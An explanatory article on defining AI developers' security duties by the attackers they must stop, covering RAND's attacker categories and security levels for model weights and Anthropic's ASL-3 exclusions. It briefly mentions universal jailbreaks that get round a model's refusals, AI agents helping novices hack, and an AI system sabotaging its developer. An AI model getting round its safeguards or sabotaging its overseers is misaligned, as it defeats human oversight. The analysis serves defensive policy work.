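# Proposals to define AI developers' security requirements by the attackers they must stop

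## What it means to set security requirements against a named attacker

A security requirement for an AI developer is a duty to protect its models and the systems around them from theft and sabotage. The duty may be set out in law, in a contract or in the company's own published policy. Since 2023, researchers, companies and lawmakers have argued over how to write it, particularly whether it should name the attacker the developer must be able to stop. The proposed attackers range from a lone criminal to the intelligence service of a large state. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and centres on protecting the models' weights.

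### What a thief of model weights gets

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers spend enormous sums on computing to produce them, but the weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic (the makers of ChatGPT and Claude), says hostile users could exploit the models with no oversight and get round their safety mechanisms. Models whose developers publish the weights on purpose give some idea of the result, as in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can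 lack oversight*. A stolen model is open in the same way, but only to the thief and anyone the thief shares it with.

Copying is also irreversible. If plutonium is stolen, the stock is short, and the police can in principle recover the material. A copied file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. An owner who does notice can change every password to prevent another theft by the same route, but this doesn't retrieve the copies, and no one can show that all of them have been deleted. A fine or lawsuit may punish someone afterwards, but security has to prevent the theft in the first place.

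Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which a rival collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that China-based AI companies do this to US models. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so securing them does little to prevent it.

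A developer already has a commercial reason to guard something so expensive. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, gives two reasons to doubt that the market will do enough without a duty. Companies in a race treat security as an expense that slows them down, and more so if they believe their rivals are skimping. And where a breach would hurt the public more than the company, the company has too little reason to pay for preventing it.

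### Three ways to write the duty

The most familiar form of security requirement is a list of controls, such as encryption, logging and annual staff training. This is a baseline requirement, meaning that the practices are the same whoever the attacker is. The UK's code of practice for AI security works this way. A second form is a general standard, such as "reasonable" or "adequate" protection, which leaves the company, and later a regulator or court, to decide what is required. The third is an attacker-specified requirement, in which the law or policy describes an attacker with certain skills and resources, and the company must be able to stop that attacker by whatever means it chooses.

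Mitch and colleagues sort requirements a little differently, into prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed ones. Requirements that specify an attacker are outcome-based, but not all outcome-based requirements specify one. The US programme for high-risk chemical plants set 18 performance standards, including deterring theft and controlling access, and let each plant choose its measures. An outcome such as deterring theft doesn't specify who the thieves are, which can greatly change the cost of achieving it.

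An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates why the choice matters. Larkfield has trained a frontier model and keeps the weights on servers in a rented data centre. Eighty engineers can read the weight files because this makes their work easier.

Suppose first that the law contains a list of controls. Larkfield must encrypt the stored files, require a second proof of identity at every login, check the background of new staff, log each access and scan its network for known flaws. It can do all this in some months. An auditor can check the settings, sample the logs and reach much the same verdict as any other auditor. Then a foreign agent pays one of the eighty engineers to copy the files. The engineer passed the background check years ago and logs in with both proofs of identity. The log records the access, and Larkfield has complied with the law throughout. Security specialists interviewed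 by Mitch and colleagues called this "check-the-box" compliance, where a company completes the steps and assumes it is secure.

Now suppose the law demands reasonable protection. Larkfield has to work out what that means, and will probably ask its lawyers what competitors do. The auditor can confirm that a security plan exists, that someone senior is in charge of it and that nothing in it falls far below industry practice. The auditor cannot settle whether eighty engineers with access are too many, because the standard sets no threshold, and if every competitor grants access just as freely, Larkfield will appear to comply. A court might disagree, but only after the weights have been stolen. Still, a vague standard never goes out of date, and Larkfield cannot excuse a stupid omission by pointing out that no list mentioned it.

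Under an attacker-specified requirement, Larkfield might have to prevent theft by five experienced intruders who have six months, half a million dollars and the help of one employee with ordinary access. Any of the eighty engineers could be the accomplice, so Larkfield might cut their number, require two people to approve any export of the files, or cap the amount of data that can leave the servers. It must also consider the other attack vectors, or ways of reaching the weights, such as stolen credentials or a technician at the data centre. The auditor can follow each vector through the plan to see where it would stop the intruders. A stronger test is to hire five intruders and give them the same time, money and inside help. If they get the weights, Larkfield has failed. If they don't, the test shows only that one team did not find a way in on one occasion. The requirement also does not oblige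 Larkfield to stop an attacker who bribes two engineers.

Real rules often mix these forms, and Mitch and colleagues found hybrids in several of the industries they studied. A regulator can also study the likely attackers, work out which measures would stop them, and give companies only the list of measures. A rule that names no attacker may therefore still be based on one.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison between organising security by activities and organising it by threats. They found that an activity-based approach protects against unknown threats as well as known ones, but makes it hard to set priorities or to tell which threats the activities cover. A threat-based approach helps defenders prepare for what attackers do, but misses everything that is not an attack. Their version of it catalogued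 attackers' techniques rather than grading attackers by strength. They advised developers to begin with the activities because that material was further developed. Even so, in October 2023 frontier AI had no equivalent of the US government's catalogue for general cybersecurity, which lists about 1,000 controls in 20 families.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have set security requirements against named attackers for decades. A design basis threat is a government's profile of the attackers, both outsiders and insiders, whom the operator of a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The state is responsible for defending against stronger attackers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such profiles in its regulations since 1979, and operators must defend against them "with high assurance". An older NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*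 (1967), exempts reactor operators from building in protection against attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) recommends the same division of responsibility to governments generally. Each state would pick a level of attacker capability above which it has the main responsibility and the operator only assists.

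### The case for naming an attacker

Naming the attacker that security must stop gives a developer and its regulator a way to judge how much protection is enough. Without that, they can't tell when to stop adding protections. Too little leaves the developer vulnerable, while too much can be very expensive and slow its work considerably. According to the IAEA, a design basis threat helps operators spend on protection against specific, relevant threats instead of generic ones, and gives the regulator a more precise basis for judging whether that protection is sufficient.

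Naming an attacker also lets readers compare companies' security. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarised a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. The scale grades protection by the attackers it should hold off, and the third level is enough for criminal gangs but not for skilled hackers who work for a government. The rating is alarming and easy to understand, even though the two companies' internal systems may have little in common. Inventories of controls would not have given such a clear comparison, and companies' own policies don't easily allow one either. Mitch and colleagues note that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft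 draw on half a dozen different standards between them.

The third attraction is that naming the attacker divides responsibility between companies and the government. A company that knows which attackers it must stop can budget for them, and a government that has accepted responsibility for the rest has to plan for them. But the division used for nuclear plants doesn't fit AI well. The NRC's rule makes the government responsible for defending against hostile foreign states. Those are the attackers that worry people most where model weights are concerned, so the same division would excuse AI developers from defending against them, which is the duty in dispute.

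### The case against

Attackers adapt, but a profile describes them as they were when it was written. The IAEA concedes that a defence built only for currently known threats might fail against future ones, and suggests that states review their profiles about every 12 to 18 months. AI may be changing what attackers can do faster than that. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, from September 2026, reports that three researchers in India from a small firm called Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, though this doesn't settle whether they could have reached the weights. Profiles tend to measure attackers by headcount, skill and money, but three people can do more when a model does much of the work. Lists of security measures also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues report that by 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security had gone more than a decade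 without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, which suggests that the objection applies to slow rule-makers at least as much as to profiles.

A profile can also be wrong from the start, either because intelligence is incomplete or because officials adjust it for policy reasons. Under the IAEA's method, officials first describe credible attackers from the evidence and then adjust the description for policy. Caution and concern for public confidence tend to raise the assumed attacker's strength, and weighing costs against benefits may lower it. These adjustments are defensible, since someone has to decide what society will pay for, but they make the final profile partly a political settlement, so people fight over it. When the NRC revised its profile in 2007, Public Citizen, a consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local campaign, challenged the new rule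 in a federal appeals court with their *Petition for Review* (2007). The strictness of nuclear security rules was also a significant issue in Congress, especially after the attacks of September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

Secrecy makes such disputes harder to have. The IAEA advises states to protect a working design basis threat as sensitive information, because an attacker who learns that a site is prepared for five intruders and one insider can bring six intruders and two insiders. But if a government keeps the threat secret, customers, investors and voters cannot tell which attackers a company is protected against, so they cannot use the requirement to compare companies.

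The hardest objection is that a company cannot easily prove it has met the requirement. If the named attacker steals its weights, it has plainly failed, but no observation establishes success in the same way. The absence of any known theft is poor evidence, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed the reviews in the *Financial Times* story because RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the method, and it shows how much a verdict depends on what the company lets the assessor see. Assessors with access still have to use judgement. Mitch and colleagues point out that auditors of flexible standards must decide for themselves what counts as sufficient.

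Letting companies judge their own security has worked badly even where the question is simple. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they were not consistently applying the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, the second proof of identity required by Larkfield's list. A developer attesting that it could defeat five professionals would have as much reason as those contractors to say yes, but would be answering a much harder question than whether a control is in place.

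Compliance is harder to prove with attacker-specified requirements than with a list of measures. An auditor can check whether a disk is encrypted, but not whether an intelligence service would have got in. The other objections apply to lists too, because whoever wrote the list had some attacker in mind, perhaps an outdated or mistaken one, and did not say which. The attacker-based approach also demands more money and expertise from both the regulator and the company, as the IAEA acknowledges. That matters less for a handful of very rich developers than it would for small firms, but the regulator would still need the extra money and expertise.

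### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every compliance regime they studied: a body with authority and expertise, a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Regimes with a weak element tended to work less well. For requirements that involve an attacker, the four elements become these questions.

1. Who names the attacker? In the nuclear case it is the government. A company that names its own can choose one it already knows how to beat.
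2. How precisely? The IAEA's model profile has entries for the number of attackers, their funding, their tools, whether an insider helps actively or passively, and whether they are willing to die. A phrase like "sophisticated actors" leaves two honest engineers free to build very different defences.
3. Who checks the defence? It may be the company itself, an auditor it pays, or a government team. Nuclear regulators evaluate each operator's security plan.
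4. What follows from failure? The usual tools are fines, the loss of a licence or contract, and bad publicity. Where a nuclear regulator must approve the security plan, the operator cannot run the site until it does. For model weights the timing matters more than the size of the penalty, because a sanction for failing a test can still prevent a theft.

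## RAND's five attacker categories and five security levels

The scale on which the *Financial Times*'s sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic comes from RAND's May 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the skill and resources behind them. It also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks in the category with the same number.

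An interim version by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny came out in 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that they had found about 40 attack vectors. RAND announced the final version on 30 May 2024 in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. This version counted 38 attack vectors, added Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley as authors, and no longer listed Matheny. All the final authors worked at RAND except Lahav, who came from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular.

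In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. Such policies often define the required security by the attackers a model should withstand, but RAND (2024) found that none yet had a concrete plan for the measures needed. The researchers wanted people outside the companies, especially policymakers, to be able to judge how much protection a given set of measures provides.

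Their main evidence was interviews with 32 experts. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, six came from the security industry and two studied insider threats. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four used to work at such companies. So close to half the interviewees worked for the companies whose security the scale grades. The researchers also drew on published accounts of attacks and held workshops where the experts could debate draft estimates.

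### Five grades of attack

| Category | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professionals; good groups on low-priority jobs |
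| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access and far fewer resources | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
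| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

These figures are upper limits, so OC3 includes any operation that is roughly as capable as ten such professionals, or less capable. The budget covers the single operation and excludes what the attacker already owns. This matters most for states, because an intelligence service can reuse, at little extra cost, a tool it spent years building.

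RAND classifies operations, and one organisation can mount operations in several categories. A skilled criminal group that attacks targets at random is running OC1 or OC2 operations. The leading states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A requirement to withstand "China" or "Russia" would therefore be incomplete unless it also specified how badly the state wants that particular company's files.

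OC3 combines two very different kinds of attacker, criminal gangs and insiders such as senior researchers. An insider has much less money and hacking skill than a gang, but already has access. RAND put the two together because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The attackers in Larkfield's case, five hired intruders with an employee's help, fit neither description exactly, since the gang in OC3 starts with no access and the insider works alone. The difference is small in practice, because RAND thinks such a gang has a good chance of bribing someone.

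### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND divided its 38 attack vectors into nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, stealing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people, such as bribery, blackmail or getting an accomplice hired.

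RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real case of the attack succeeding, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought a new technique was likely to work. Many of the real cases are mundane. The attackers who breached the password manager LastPass started by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. The list also includes distillation, which needs no access to the weights, because RAND considers ways to mimic the weights as well as steal them.

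For each vector, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation in each category would succeed in using it. Each score from 1 to 5 covers 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

Social engineering, or tricking an employee into giving up access, scores 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 across the five categories. An amateur has roughly an even chance of success, and attackers from OC3 upwards are very likely to succeed. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. A lone hacker will seldom succeed, but a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 per cent chance, the same as an intelligence service on a routine operation. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's timing or stray radio emissions, score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Even a state making its greatest effort has only about an even chance.

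RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief directly closer to the weights, so these figures are not the chance of stealing them. The experts were asked to imagine an average technology company with only the security that everyone can get. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND took a rough centre of the answers, which were sometimes ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and threw out claims that known cases contradicted. It also marked seven vectors, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly.

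An amateur scores above 1, meaning a better than 20 per cent chance of success, on ten of the 38 vectors. An opportunistic professional does so on 15, a syndicate or insider on 29, a state's routine operation on 37, and its top-priority operation on all 38. The largest increase is between OC2 and OC3, where bribery, extortion and break-ins at staff members' homes become realistic.

### What each level promises

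RAND gives each security level a definition and a benchmark. The definition is an attacker-specified requirement. For example, a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 operations. The benchmark is a baseline requirement, a list of measures that RAND, after consulting the experts, estimated to be the minimum for achieving that outcome. A company could take every measure on the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen by OC3 attackers, or it could stop them with other measures.

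SL1 should stop amateurs. Its benchmark includes a second proof of identity at login, access logs, regular software updates and basic training for new staff. Companies get much of this by using modern commercial products and cloud providers. RAND warns that SL1 will reliably stop only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. The company keeps the weights only on servers, not laptops, tracks every copy, brings in outside reviewers and rewards members of the public who report flaws. Most of this is good industry practice, but it is hard to apply everywhere without gaps. SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

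At SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders, the defenders must assume that the attacker has access or skills they don't know about. Staff can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying hard, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats and pays an elite outside team to attack its defences. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

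SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading states. These attackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else does, so critical points need hardware protection. One such measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the servers. Frontier models take up terabytes, and at one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy out, which gives someone a chance to notice. Another is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory even while the model is running. A company at SL4 also tests its employees' integrity, vets its investors and maintains four independent layers of security.

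RAND defines SL5 in weaker terms than the lower levels, asking only for a plausible case that the system would stop most OC5 attacks. Its benchmark has eight independent security layers and keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network cut off from the outside world. In 2024 RAND thought that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

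### From an attacker to a level

To build the lists, RAND started from the rule that a measure against a particular vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching attacker category scores above 1 for that vector.

Suppose Larkfield's board wants to protect the weights from five experienced criminals with six months and half a million dollars. That exceeds OC2, which allows for one person and $10,000, but falls within OC3's ten people and $1 million, so the company needs SL3. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so SL3 is the first level that requires defences against a bribed engineer. Side-channel attacks still score 1 for OC3, so Larkfield doesn't yet need to guard against radio emissions from its servers.

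If the board instead decides that the more likely thief is a foreign intelligence service conducting a routine operation, the category becomes OC4 and the required level becomes SL4. Eight more vectors score above 1, including side-channel attacks, armed break-ins and planting a spy as a job candidate. The spy would have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success. If the foreign government made Larkfield one of its top priorities, that chance would rise above 80 per cent.

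The researchers did not apply the rule mechanically. Planting a rogue portable device scores 2 even for amateurs, so the rule would put the countermeasures in SL1, but routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices appear only in SL3. Experts commented on the lists over several rounds, partly to allow for how measures interact. The procedure also doesn't determine which attacker a company should prepare for, and RAND says the levels do not imply what security a company ought to have.

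RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details of SL3, but they differed fundamentally on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 list would already stop every attacker in the world, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that only a few tens of people should have access to the weights, which would rule out access for all eighty of Larkfield's engineers, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They argued just as heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Lahav's company, Irregular, calls the benchmarks preliminary and claims only that they "roughly achieve each level".

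RAND also didn't try to supply everything a compliance standard would need. It left others to decide who chooses the security level, who checks the defence and what happens if the defence falls short. Its lists deal with theft of the weights, so a company that met them might still be open to sabotage, such as the poisoning of its training data.

### How far to trust the numbers

The scores are the judgements of a few dozen people, but percentages make them look like measurements. Military takeover scores 2 for OC5, which literally means that a state's top-priority operation has at least a one-in-five chance of seizing an average technology company by force, even after accounting for whether the state would be willing to try. The score makes more sense if it means "not quite unthinkable". RAND also defines the scores inconsistently, in one place as the chances of an arbitrary attacker in the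 category and in another as the chances of the attacker who is best at that technique. The difference can be very large in a category that includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

The lowest score is also a problem because it covers everything from impossible attacks to those with a 20 per cent chance of success. Under the rule, a vector that scores 1 needs no countermeasure at that level. But if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds, but the rule uses the score for a single operation.

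Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made their estimates more carefully in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted attack, using RAND's categories for the attackers. For one kind of attack, nine security experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The intervals show how uncertain the experts were, which RAND's single digits do not. Even after this discussion, their estimates differed a good deal, more over quantities such as the number of attackers than over probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

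RAND's levels need much less precision than its scores suggest, because the rule depends only on whether a score is above 1. Whether bribery by a syndicate deserves a 3 or a 5 makes no difference. But an error between 1 and 2 can change which level a defence belongs to, and five of the eight vectors that separate SL4 from SL3 score exactly 2 for OC4. One of the five is side-channel attacks, which were also among the vectors the experts disagreed about most. Had the consensus been one point lower, the rule would have moved the defences against them from SL4 to SL5. RAND's researchers thought that any wrong score was more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

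### Testing a level

Hiring intruders, as Larkfield might, is a reasonable test for the lower levels. An OC3 operation costs at most $1 million and needs ten professionals, whom a rich company could hire. But even a series of such tests would prove little. If ten separate teams tried and all failed, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of about one in four that the next team would succeed. The ten attempts might cost $10 million. For OC4 the company would need a hundred people for a year, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which only a government could provide.

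The benchmarks are better at showing that a company has not reached a level than that it has. RAND suggests using them to see whether a company consistently falls short of what the experts expect or just meets the same goal in a slightly different way. One serious gap can be enough to show that a company falls short, because many of the attack vectors are independent routes to the weights, and strength against one doesn't make up for weakness against another. If Larkfield has excellent encryption but no defence against bribery, an assessor can say with some confidence that it is not at SL3. The assessor can say only that the experts would not have expected Larkfield to fail if it has everything on the list.

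### Other scales called SL

Industrial engineers also use "SL" for the security levels in ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for the control systems of factories and power plants. That scale includes SL4 as its highest level, so a supplier could truthfully advertise SL4 equipment that no one has judged against RAND's OC4. RAND's own SL4 list adds to the confusion because one of its measures is Level 3 of an unrelated scheme for software suppliers. A law or contract can avoid this confusion by naming the scale it uses.

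RAND has since relabeled its security levels for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set of levels for research secrets, and keeps "SL" as the general term for both.

### Attackers with AI

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), commissioned by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Participants attempted exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed systems. Chatbots from August 2025 gave them no statistically significant advantage, and they almost never solved the harder exercises, even with eight hours.

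In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to AI agents that anyone could use in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, with instructions containing no real knowledge of hacking. All the exercises together cost less than $20, a fiftieth of the OC1 budget.

Nobody was defending those systems, so the result applies better to neglected software than to a guarded AI company. Real attacks point in the same direction, though. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In one case, described in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, two Chinese undergraduates had AI agents search for software flaws around the clock. In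 one month the agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. RAND's table gives a capable individual a 20 to 40 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a single zero-day, and at most 20 per cent for having them at scale. The undergraduates' results are hard to reconcile with those scores, even allowing that some of the flaws may not have been real or usable and that Anthropic chose its most notable cases.

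How much this damages the scale depends on which attackers gain most from AI. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that attackers in the middle of the range gain most, and that AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without creating new kinds. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. If all attackers gain about equally, the categories stay in the same order and companies have to strengthen the defences at every level. If weaker attackers gain more, the gaps between categories shrink, and SL2 is no longer enough for a company that chose it because only amateurs and opportunists were likely to attack.

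Irregular's *Offense at Scale* adds that most threat models depend on "attacker scarcity". In its example, a software firm with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert attackers because they are few and have better targets. Frontier developers never had this protection because they are the better targets. But they would also face more attempts if expert attackers became less scarce, and each additional attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

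The category definitions can accommodate AI's help to attackers better than the table of scores can. They equate an operation's capability with that of a given number of professionals, so one person whose agents do the work of ten is running an OC3 operation. AI also can't give a criminal everything that distinguishes the higher categories, such as legal cover or a tap on the phone network. Defenders may be gaining from AI too, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, and exercises without defenders don't measure this.

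But RAND never specified what tools the attackers have, and ten professionals can do more with the tools of 2026 than ten could in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions word for word in July 2026. A law that required companies to meet the definition of SL3 would therefore become stricter every year without being amended, and a company might not know when it had stopped complying. If the law required the 2024 benchmark instead, it would become laxer as attackers improved.

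### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

The new report covers algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These can be more valuable to a thief than any one model, because a rival with enough computing power and skilled staff can use them in every model it trains afterwards. They are also harder to guard. Weights are large files stored in known places, but an insight may be in code, in a slide deck and in the memories of many researchers, and some are short enough to reveal in a casual conversation.

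Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker categories. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and listed 44 attack vectors, most of them from the report on weights. Six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing secrets out of a researcher in conversation, and hiring or questioning former employees. The experts worried most about people, and rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these exploit carelessness and need little skill.

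These scores have a different basis from those in the 2024 table, so the two sets aren't comparable. Each expert answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore seems to reflect how many experts thought an attack possible, not how likely it is to work.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the measures that protect weights. They rely chiefly on dividing knowledge so that no one has all of it. At ISL2, insights are informally shared only with the teams that need to know. ISL3 has formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption and restricts foreign travel. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments or work on the insights remotely, and researchers may have to live on site. Experts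 from the intelligence world mostly thought soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms were essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms were necessary or worth the money.

RAND's summary of the report calls the framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes what a company would probably have to do if it wanted, or others expected it, to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve protection, because an insight's value to a thief depends on the thief's own resources, and its value to the company may last only until someone else discovers it. There is also no agreement on whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society, and some insights may do more good if the company publishes them. A company may also protect some assets more than others.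 The report gives the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights but stays at level 2 for its insights because it thinks thieves are more likely to try to steal the weights.

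## The attackers that AI companies' own safety frameworks say they must stop

RAND left others to decide which attacker a company should prepare for, and the leading developers have mostly decided for themselves in their safety frameworks. These are published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards the company will apply. A framework typically sets a threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes how the company must secure a model's weights once the model reaches it.

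These documents change often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July, so any statement about what a company has promised needs a date.

### Whom Anthropic promises to stop

Anthropic describes the attackers it must stop in the most detail. Its main document is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under this policy, the company will maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 covers both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. It is part of Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3.

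The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Like RAND, Anthropic sorted states by the kind of operation they mount.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop a state programme that specifically targets it, for instance with a novel chain of attacks or by compromising an insider. Nor does it promise to stop about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", a misleading name because the term covers anyone inside the company, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request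 temporary access.

All eighty of Larkfield's engineers would count as sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 excludes. If one of them took a bribe and copied the files, Larkfield would not have broken a promise modelled on ASL-3, but the theft would count against it under RAND's SL3, which covers such insiders. A company can therefore fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. This is consistent with the outside reviews, reported by Faisal, that placed Anthropic at or just below SL3.

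Anthropic does have defences against the attackers it excludes. When it introduced ASL-3, it said it was using more than 100 security controls, aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. The February report describes ten, including requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, allowing only pre-approved software on staff devices, and limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Stolen credentials should also be useless outside approved network locations. Several of these measures would hinder a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service, but Anthropic hasn't promised that they would be enough to stop either.

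### The insider change of May 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a required outcome and clarified which attackers were in scope. It also published non-binding plans for the controls it would use. Several dealt with insiders, including an insider threat programme, an end to persistent high-privilege access to the weights, and outside teams to simulate insider attacks. The company also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders.

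At that time the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

The policy's changelog gives Anthropic's reasons. For weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's refusals, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It believed the few employees able to steal the weights didn't change the risk much. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but for those Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing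 the weights.

This argument is coherent, and it rightly starts from the harm and works back to the attacker. It is weaker when the thief shares the weights, because an employee who posts them online gives everyone an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. A universal jailbreak may still be more likely, but Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds out about it, and it can't recall weights that have been posted.

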